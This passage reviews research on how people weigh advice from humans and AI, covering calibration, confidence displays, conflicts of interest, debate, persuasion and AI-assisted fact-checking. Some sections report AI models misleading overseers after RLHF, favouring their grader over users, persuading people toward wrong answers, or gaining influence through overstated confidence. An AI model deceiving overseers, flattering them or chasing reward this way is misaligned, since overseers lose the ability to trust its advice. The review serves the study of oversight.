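| 70% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 93.2% |

An AI with 70% accuracy and excellent resolution is a better partner here than one with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75. In the bottom row, where the AI is right 90% of the time, this human adds less than a point unless the AI is very good at identifying its own mistakes.

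Li and Steyvers tested the formula on 28,997 labels that 145 people had given to distorted photographs, each marked with low, medium or high confidence. They paired these people with 20 versions of image-classifying programs. Pairs tended to be more accurate when either the person or the program had higher resolution, although the effect of the AI's resolution was only about half what the formula predicted (a regression coefficient of 0.07 against 0.15). A statistical rule combined the answers, and the people never saw the programs' answers. The study therefore measures how much resolution could help a team, but doesn't show whether people would use it well.

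Developers can often correct calibration afterwards. If verdicts marked "99%" are right 85% of the time, developers can relabel them "85%". Relabelling can't add resolution, because it doesn't separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

Better calibration may not improve the team's decisions either. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the same photographs and made one classifier's confidence more or less extreme without changing its first choice. They combined each version with a human label, using a table of how often people confuse one category with another. The best-calibrated version never produced the best team.

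The combining rule counted the same evidence twice, because the person and the classifier had looked at the same photograph. A second test used images of skin lesions. A simulated human who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location did best with the best-calibrated classifier. When the simulated human had only the image the classifier had, the team was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier.

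Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that these combinations generally lose some of what the human knows. The rule receives the person's label but not their confidence. In their simulation, the team's probabilities were perfectly calibrated for the groups of cases that the AI could tell apart. For the groups that the human could tell apart, the probabilities were off by about 9 points when the human's and the AI's evidence overlapped and 14 when it was separate. If overseers recorded their confidence along with their verdicts, the rule would have more information to use.

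### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally see only the text it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well that text conveys the model's confidence. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that it was right.

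The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so this overestimate would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

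In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected how much people believed the answer. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating the answer and the model's confidence.

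The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and had higher resolution, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they chose a different answer than the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps an overseer only if they can find a better one, for example by checking a source.

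*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiled a table of numerical values for 115 expressions of probability, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite", with each value based on an average of 336 human ratings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that most language models interpret these expressions much as people do, although interpretations of "possible" varied a lot between models. A few models couldn't translate consistently between words and numbers.

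Models hedge too little and in the wrong places. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested stated higher confidence in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's, and that this extra confidence made calibration worse. An overseer asking for a model's confidence in an answer should therefore present the answer as someone else's.

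Models that reason at length before answering produce a written record of that reasoning, called a reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether such traces help people spot mistakes in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the study's difficult entrance-exam problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. The last column gives advice discrimination (d′), calculated from the paper's figures.

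| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. This doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell the difference. The groups differed in acceptance bias, with readers of the trace accepting more right answers and more wrong ones. The two-sided format is therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right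 one.

With 25 people in each group, even the gain from 53.8% accuracy with no explanation to 60.4% could be due to chance. The participants also could not check the answers, whereas many overseers can check an objection against the evidence.

### The overseer's own confidence

How far people move toward advice also depends on how sure they already are. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) asked 24 people which of two boxes held more dots. Participants answered, rated their confidence, and on many trials then heard from an advisor about 10 percentage points more accurate than they were.

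When the advisor disagreed, people changed their minds on 54% of trials in the quarter where they were least confident. As their confidence rose across the other three quarters, the rate fell to 34%, 20% and 11%. Some decline makes sense, because people were more often right when they felt sure. But their confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right, averaging 18 out of 50 on right answers and 14 on wrong ones.

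They also switched to the advisor's answer too rarely to begin with. If a person is right 71% of the time and an advisor 80%, and their errors are unrelated, the advisor is right in 62% of disagreements. The person should keep their own answer only when their chance of being right on that trial is above 80%. In the blocks with free advice, participants switched in 32% of disagreements. Advice raised their accuracy from 71% to 76%, but always copying the advisor would have raised it to about 80%.

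In other blocks, a right answer earned five points, a wrong one lost five, and participants could buy advice for one point. They bought it about 80% of the time when they were least sure and never when they were most sure. People whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones (higher resolution) also timed their requests more consistently (a correlation of 0.67). A system that gives advice only on request therefore works worst for overseers who can't tell when they are wrong.

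Wang and Du (2018) found in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* that people discounted advice less on hard tasks, where they were less confident. The advisor may find those tasks just as hard, so lower confidence is not in itself a reason to follow the advice.

### Advisors that stay silent

An advisor can also signal low confidence by giving no advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an AI advisor that speaks only when it expects to help a particular person. It estimates how likely that person is to be right, how likely the advice is to be right, and how likely the person is to accept it, given how confident each side is. It also allows for the time people spend reconsidering when advice contradicts them. In simplified form, the advisor speaks when

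chance of acceptance × (advice's chance of being right − person's chance of being right) > cost of reconsidering

In simulations based on real data about human behaviour, this advisor added more value than conventional ones and did not make decisions worse when it had nothing useful to add.

The acceptance term creates a problem for oversight because the people least likely to listen would get the fewest warnings, including when they are confidently wrong. Suppose the advice has a 65% chance of being right, the overseer has a 35% chance, and reconsidering is as bad as losing 5 points of accuracy. If the overseer accepts such advice half the time, the expected gain is 15 points, so the advisor speaks. A very confident overseer might accept it only one time in ten, which lowers the expected gain to 3 points, so the advisor stays silent. Placing a high value on preventing dangerous mistakes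 would restore most of the lost warnings.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react to an AI advisor that sometimes gives no advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group always received advice. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input useful. For this group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

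Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% accepted the advice after the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38% when it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI was sometimes silent, which the researchers think explains why they accepted its advice more often.

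The comparison group's experience also differed because, on two decisions, the AI recommended switching to another option even when the person's first choice was equally good. Part of the gap may come from experts getting tired of these pointless suggestions.

The silences were also random, so they carried no information about the advice that followed. Greater acceptance was harmless here because the AI's advice was always sound, but the result suggests that an advisor can gain influence with confident users just by claiming to speak selectively.

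### Confidence that deserves more weight

Overseers should give more weight to a confidence signal if the advisor has been right more often in checked cases where it gave that signal. Suppose an advisor's "certain" verdicts are right 90% of the time and its "fairly certain" verdicts 65% of the time. An overseer who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case should accept the "certain" verdicts and keep their own judgment on the "fairly certain" ones, whatever percentages those words usually suggest.

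The internal probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study pass this test, and so would hedges that a developer matches to such probabilities, but the length of an explanation does not. Selective advice passes only if someone has also checked the advice the AI would have given when it stayed silent, and found it less accurate than the advice it gave.

Without such checks, an adviser can easily gain influence by overstating its confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people in three groups to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was 70% accurate for every group, but its stated confidence differed between groups.

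| AI's average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI overstated its confidence by 10 points, adoption of its advice was 13 points higher, but people gained less from the advice. Only 26% of the people who received this advice noticed that the AI was overconfident.

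In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about any miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and people followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more correct advice, so their accuracy didn't improve. An organisation with a record of the AI's verdicts could avoid this by correcting the displayed confidence figures instead of warning people that the figures are wrong.

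A scoring rule can penalize exaggeration once the outcome is known. Suppose the advisor thinks there is a 70% chance that an action is safe. If the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.29 for stating 99%. The higher penalty deters exaggeration only if the advisor cares more about its score than about the decision.

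Consistently exaggerated confidence also takes time to detect. If an advisor states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the overseer needs to check about 84 verdicts before the gap is twice the typical chance variation. If the advisor exaggerated only on a few important verdicts, its overall figures would barely change.

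## Experiments with advisors who may mislead

In most of the experiments so far, the advisors had nothing to gain from a wrong decision. When people have reason to suspect an advisor, they give its advice less weight, but they can go wrong by doubting honest advice or believing dishonest advice. Some advisors also change what they say once they expect people to suspect them.

### Suspicion of an honest advisor

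Jaquiery, who simulated how a habit of discounting advice could evolve, also tested whether people discount advice more when they expect deceit. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants dated historical events by placing a marker that covered 11 years on a timeline. They then saw an advisor's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and gave a final answer.

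In Experiment 5, each participant had two advisors. The instructions said that one would give the best advice it could, and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". In fact the computer drew both advisors' markers from the same distribution around the right year. Participants got no feedback in these rounds. In Experiment 6, a new advisor appeared each time, and participants knew only whether it came from a helpful group or from a group in which some members might mislead them.

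| | Experiment 5 (17 people) | Experiment 6 (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice rated deceptive | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Weight on advice rated possibly deceptive | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Weight on advice rated honest | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Rated honest, from the trusted source | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rated honest, from the suspect source | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The last two rows show that a suspect source had less influence even when participants thought a particular piece of advice was honest. Discounting such advice can be sensible, because a good lie looks honest, but nobody was lying here, so it made participants less accurate. In Experiment 5 the advice was off by about 8 years on average and participants' first answers by 19, so the best weight on the advice was roughly 0.85 if the errors were unrelated. Participants finished about 8 years off with the trusted advisor and 14 with the suspect one. Part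 of that gap already existed in their first answers, and the difference in how much the two advisors helped was not statistically significant.

These samples are too small to estimate how much suspicion reduces the weight people give to advice. The comparison of 0.67 with 0.48 rests on 15 people who each saw six pieces of advice per advisor, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.54 to 0.80 and 0.34 to 0.62). Jaquiery also stopped collecting data once the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, passed 3. Stopping at that point tends to exaggerate an effect. In Experiment 6 the factor was 2.91, just short of the threshold, after Jaquiery excluded 25 of the 71 people recruited. An earlier run of Experiment 5 gave the same result, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

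The honesty ratings also confound the comparison between the weights people gave to "honest" advice from the trusted and suspect sources. People were more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own first answer, especially if it came from the suspect source. The advice they rated honest was therefore selected differently for each source.

This habit fails when an overseer's own first answer is badly wrong, as does a rule that gives less weight to advice far from that answer. With the trusted advisor, participants generally moved almost all the way to the advice, even when it was far from their first answer.

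Jaquiery also describes a 2011 experiment by Soll and Mannes that bears on why people favour their own judgment. They showed people their own earlier estimates next to advice, but secretly swapped some of the labels. People gave more weight to whichever figure was labelled as their own. If they had been relying on their memory of the reasons behind their estimate, as Yaniv suggests, they should have favoured their real estimate under either label. The result fits better with a general habit of trusting oneself more than other sources.

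### Reading an advisor's incentives

People who can see what an advisor stands to gain don't need a warning that the advisor may mislead them. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of people answer the same questions online. The second player could revise their answer after seeing either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer, which Watson and Morgan call "spying" on the first player. The payoffs made the players partners, rivals or neither.

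Advice was least honest between rivals, and second players were also least influenced by first players in that condition, so people discounted more where advice was worse. Second players who had a choice preferred spying on the first player's own answer to getting advice, which makes sense because the first player had no reason to falsify that answer. Oddly, advice was more influential than spying when second players could choose between them, and less influential when they couldn't.

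An overseer could try something similar with an AI advisor by comparing its recommendation with the answer it gives when it has nothing to gain from persuading anyone. This is useful only if the advisor can't tell that the overseer will compare the two.

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths explain how to judge advice by the advisor's motives in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. If someone who recommends a credit card earns nothing from your signing up, they probably recommend it because they think it's good. If they earn $1,000, the money is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is good. But if they care about you, the money should lower your trust less, because they would be less willing to mislead you for it.

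*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested this model on 626 people with stories about credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit card story, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, with a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People believed the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller when they expected the recommender to care about them.

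A crude rule that subtracts the advisor's incentive from their goodwill predicted these answers about as well as the full model. A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the rule from the model by having the advisor and the listener now split the bonus equally, so a larger bonus was good for both. People trusted the advice more as the bonus rose, as the model predicted, whereas the crude rule predicted they would trust it less.

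People can therefore adjust in the right direction for a motive they understand. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether they adjust by the right amount, because the stories were hypothetical and the researchers fitted some of the model's settings to participants' answers. The researchers also excluded from the second experiment 83 people who hadn't understood that the rewards were shared. The stories stated exactly what the advisor would earn, but nobody can give an overseer an equally exact account of what a trained AI system is aiming for.

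### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A common remedy for biased advice is to make advisors disclose what they stand to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argued that this can leave listeners worse off, because advisors react to the disclosure too.

Their experiment had 147 students, some acting as advisors and others as estimators, and went like this:

1. An advisor examines a jar of coins closely, knowing that it holds between $10 and $30, and writes down a suggested value.
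2. An estimator receives the suggestion, sees the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and writes an estimate.
3. The estimator earns more for a more accurate estimate. The advisor earns more either for an accurate estimate or for a high one, depending on the condition.
4. The advisor privately states their own best estimate, and earns a bonus if it is accurate.

In two conditions, the advisor gained from high estimates, and the advice form disclosed this in only one of them. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that the jars were worth $18.16 on average.

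| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

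Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more, since the average gap between suggestion and estimate grew from $5.17 to $7.64, but this increase could be due to chance and was too small to offset the added exaggeration. Their errors grew by about 30%.

The table also shows that with disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, at $18.14. People tend to underestimate coins in a jar, so the inflated advice happened to push them toward the truth. Errors were still larger because estimates were too high for some jars and people and too low for others.

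Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of local houses, which people can judge better. Each estimator had the same advisor for four houses, and the advisor had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which moved their estimates toward the right price, but disclosure affected what people earned in much the same way as in the first experiment.

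Cain suggests that the advisors may exaggerate to cancel the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both mechanisms in later experiments. An AI advisor may have no guilt that a warning could relieve, but it could learn to exaggerate if its training rewarded it for influencing people who discount its advice.

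Warnings can also fail even when the advisor doesn't react to them. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and some that the figure was random. Students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings had no significant effect.

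Other researchers found conditions in which disclosure helped. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews and criticises three such studies. In Koch and Schmidt's experiments, disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisors could build reputations. Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it worked when it reminded advisors of a professional duty to put clients first.

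Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisors a very narrow range for the true value, so feedback often exposed an inflated figure as a deliberate lie. In the coin experiment, the range was wide enough for an advisor to pass off a high suggestion as an honest mistake. Cain is defending his own results here, but disclosure does seem to help more when the listener can find out afterwards that the advisor lied.

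Whether it would help an overseer therefore depends on the task. If an AI checker says a program passes a test, the overseer can run the test. If the checker says a long plan is low-risk, a false answer may look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

Cain and Banker describe work by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. People complied less when they could refuse in private, so this pressure should be weaker for someone who reviews an AI's advice alone.

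In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars. They argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. Their argument depends on clients noticing who gave them bad advice, which overseers of AI often can't do.

### Advisors who want their advice accepted

An advisor who doesn't prefer any particular decision can still mislead because they want the listener to agree. *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on this, in which all 346 participants acted as advisors.

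Participants saw a photograph of a property with a price 20% above or below the real one. They advised someone else whether the real price was higher or lower, and how much to bet on it. In one session they gave this advice without knowing the other person's opinion. Later they saw the same properties again, usually with that opinion shown. The other person didn't exist, and the computer had set the opinions to contradict half of the participant's earlier judgments.

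Seeing the other person's opinion nearly doubled the odds that an advisor's advice agreed with it. In this first study, advisors had reason to please the other person because they believed that person's rating would set their bonus. In the second study, the bonus depended on accuracy, and seeing the opinion still raised the odds of agreement by about 65%. Advisors were more likely to switch toward a correct opinion than a wrong one, but they also switched toward wrong ones, even when they had been more confident than the person they were advising.

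Some of this could be honest learning from a second opinion. To check, Luo and colleagues added a session in which participants advised on the same properties again, either for the same person or for someone new. Those advising someone new were more likely to drop their earlier changes. If they had changed their advice only because they found the other opinion convincing, it shouldn't have mattered whom they were advising.

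In the third and fourth studies, advisors found out after each round whether the other person had accepted their advice. In some phases of the third study, this person accepted advice 70% of the time when the advisor agreed with them and 30% when the advisor disagreed. In other phases, these rates were reversed. Advisors agreed somewhat less often when disagreement was more likely to be accepted, but only about 60% of them adapted in this way. In the model that best fitted their choices, advisors learned more from acceptance and less from rejection when they had agreed than when they had disagreed, so they kept believing that agreement worked after it had stopped working. Advisors in the fourth study adapted similarly when acceptance was rare.

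An advisor like this is worse for an overseer than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the overseer is right 75% of the time and the advisor 85%, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the overseer is right 94% of the time. Now suppose the advisor sees the overseer's verdict first and adopts it in 40% of disagreements. The advisor's accuracy falls only from 85% to 81%, but the two now agree on 81% of cases instead of 68%, and the overseer is right in only 85% of those. In about one case in twelve, the advisor now endorses a mistake it would have corrected.

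The simplest protection is not to show the advisor the overseer's verdict, but chatbot users often include their own view in the question.

### Distrust of repeated and revised advice

Overseers who can't see an advisor's aims may look for clues in how its advice changes over time. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* that people distrust both advisors who change their advice and advisors who keep repeating it.

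In one experiment, a hidden pot holds either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse. In each round, an advisor draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and sends a hint of "blue" or "red". A guesser guesses the colour of the pot. The pot stays the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so the advisor's evidence builds up. The advisor may be honest, or may earn money only when the guesser says a particular colour. The guesser knows the chance that the advisor is honest, which is 50%, 80% or 100%.

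A guesser who draws no balls should follow every hint as long as there is any chance that the advisor is honest, because an honest advisor's hint carries information and a biased advisor's hint, which carries none, is no worse than a guess. Yet when the advisor was a person who might be biased, people followed only about 75% of hints. The odds of following a hint fell by more than half if it had just changed, and by about a fifth with each extra repetition of the same hint.

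Both reactions are partly reasonable. A change in the hinted colour suggests that the advisor is honest, because a biased advisor has no reason to change, but it also shows that the evidence is nearly balanced. A long run of identical hints could come from strong evidence or from a biased advisor. Neither a change nor a long run justifies rejecting a hint when the guesser has no other information. When guessers knew that the advisor was honest, repetition no longer reduced their trust, but changes still did.

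Some guessers could also draw one ball themselves each round, which gave them weak evidence they could use to catch bad advice. They followed wrong hints less often, and the share of correct guesses didn't fall.

Kamijo and colleagues also replaced the human advisors with computer programs. People followed the programs more, but the average difference was only about 6 percentage points and could be due to chance. The difference was clearest for biased advisors, at about 15 points. A biased program mostly repeats its preferred colour whatever the balls show, so there is little benefit in following it more.

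The paper concludes that algorithmic advice may ease the problem, but there are other explanations for the difference. Guessers knew the program's decision rule, including its 10% error rate, but not how a human advisor decided. The programs also gave better advice, because they used all the balls drawn so far while people mostly reacted to the latest three. Where advisors might be biased, the games with programs lasted 20 rounds and those with people lasted 10. When a program might be biased, guessers still clearly trusted it less after it changed its hint. A language model with unknown aims is closer to the human advisors in this game than to a program with a published rule.

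### AI advisors that argue for a wrong answer

Most experiments in which an AI deliberately argues for a wrong answer come from research on debate. In a debate, two advocates defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single advocate who defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, so a judge who scores higher has at least some ability to tell good advice from bad.

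*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) had judges answer questions about stories that only the advocates could read. The judges were right 74% of the time with one human advocate and 84% with two. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the advocates. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

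Judges in those studies had few opinions of their own about the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to decide whether claims about it were true. Judges were more accurate after hearing two opposed AIs than after questioning one that was right half the time. They also made fewer harmful changes of mind, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The benefits were largest for people with mainstream views, though debate reduced overconfidence among sceptics.

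A second advocate helps because it can point out what the first has left out, which a judge without access to the evidence can't easily do. This works only if the second advocate really opposes the first, and two copies of the same model might not.

These studies also assume an advisor that is wrong half the time, far more often than people would tolerate in ordinary use. An overseer who adopted every answer from an advisor that is right more than 84% of the time would be more accurate than Michael and colleagues' participants were after debates. Debate is more attractive when the overseer suspects that the advisor often lies on a particular kind of case, or has no record showing whether it does.

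Researchers often use a weaker AI as the judge because it is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results may not apply to human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference in its title, even though its consultancy instructions tell the judge to probe weak reasoning and expose inconsistencies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, but its judge was apparently also a model. If the finding held with human judges, honest advocates would have a slight advantage, though a model that practised defending false claims might overcome it.

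*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders. People taking a quiz chatted with a persuader who pushed them toward either a right or a wrong answer. In both cases, Claude persuaded quiz-takers more often than the humans did. It made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones, so they weren't able to take its good advice and reject the bad.

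In these experiments, researchers told the AI which answer to defend. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that misleading advice can also arise from ordinary training, without anyone asking the model to deceive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people with limited time to check were more likely to accept their wrong answers. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

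In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model pursues its grader's approval for its own sake. A model that starts writing code in a style it believes its grader likes could be trying to please the grader, or it could think that users want the same style. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, and observed which preference the models followed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, and the later versions favored the grader more. That run had no safety training, so the result may not apply to released models. But it shows that training can make a model favor its grader over the people it is meant to serve, so an overseer can't assume that a trained advisor is honest. If the overseer's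 approvals feed into the reward, such a model has a reason to give whatever advice the overseer is likely to accept.

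## Experiments on oversight tasks

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers made up, about things such as clouds of dots or jars of coins. Two recent studies had people do actual oversight work with help from an honest but fallible AI. One found a clear gain from combining people with the AI, and the other found almost none.

### Fact-checking a chatbot

Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

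The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for this job. It handles a sentence like this:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It picks out the most relevant quotes. Software confirms that each one appears word for word in the search results.
4. It explains what the quotes imply and gives a verdict on each claim.
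5. It marks the whole sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority as the checker's confidence.

Online recruits, 475 in all, judged the same sentences with web searches but no AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix), and the AI was right 87.7%.

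### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers then applied confidence routing with a threshold of 0.62, which left people to decide the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences can be calculated from the totals.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
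| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, getting about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. It worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were only somewhat harder for people. Between the first row and the second, the AI's accuracy drops by about 32 points and people's by about 11.

The possible gain is limited, though. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but its confidence was above the threshold on more than half of those, so no one reviewed them. Even if people had judged all 280 low-confidence sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

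Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that scored best on these 1,918 sentences, and they acknowledge that they didn't set aside separate data for choosing it. A threshold picked this way will partly fit chance patterns in the sample, so the rule would probably score a little below 89.3% on new sentences. The reported significance (p = 0.012) doesn't account for how the threshold was chosen either.

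The overstatement is probably small. A range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and the same threshold gave 90.3% when the researchers collected new human ratings months later. But the later ratings covered the same sentences and used the same AI verdicts, so if the AI did worse than usual on those 280 sentences by chance, the later figure is also too high. Choosing the threshold on one batch of sentences and testing it on another would avoid this problem.

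The answers treated as correct also came from people, which may bias the comparison. If the trained raters and the online raters misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the online raters are scored as right and an AI that read it correctly is scored as wrong. The researchers reviewed some of the trained raters' verdicts and found them very accurate, but ambiguous sentences are probably more common in cases where the AI is unsure.

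### What to show the person who checks

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI does worse than the people it would advise, so its help might not do any good. To find out, the researchers split people into ten groups of about 72 and varied which parts of the checker's output each group saw. One group got no help, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results plus the selected quotes, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The tenth saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

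The table gives the accuracy of individual raters for five of the ten groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
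| Two opposed write-ups | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing overseers the AI's verdict with its reasoning raised their accuracy a lot when the AI was right and lowered it about as much when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence made little difference. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong.

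The difference looks much like the one between advice discrimination and acceptance bias. Raters' agreement with the AI's verdict can stand in for acceptance, even in the groups that never saw the verdict. Measured this way, d′ is 0.85 with no help, 0.95 with reasoning and verdicts, and 1.18 with evidence alone. The bias c is −0.14 with no help, −0.60 with reasoning and verdicts, and −0.23 with evidence alone. So the verdicts mostly made raters agree with the AI more, while the evidence made them better at telling when it was right.

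One likely reason is that a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence. If the checker finds the right web page but misreads a date on it, someone who sees only the quote can still read the date correctly.

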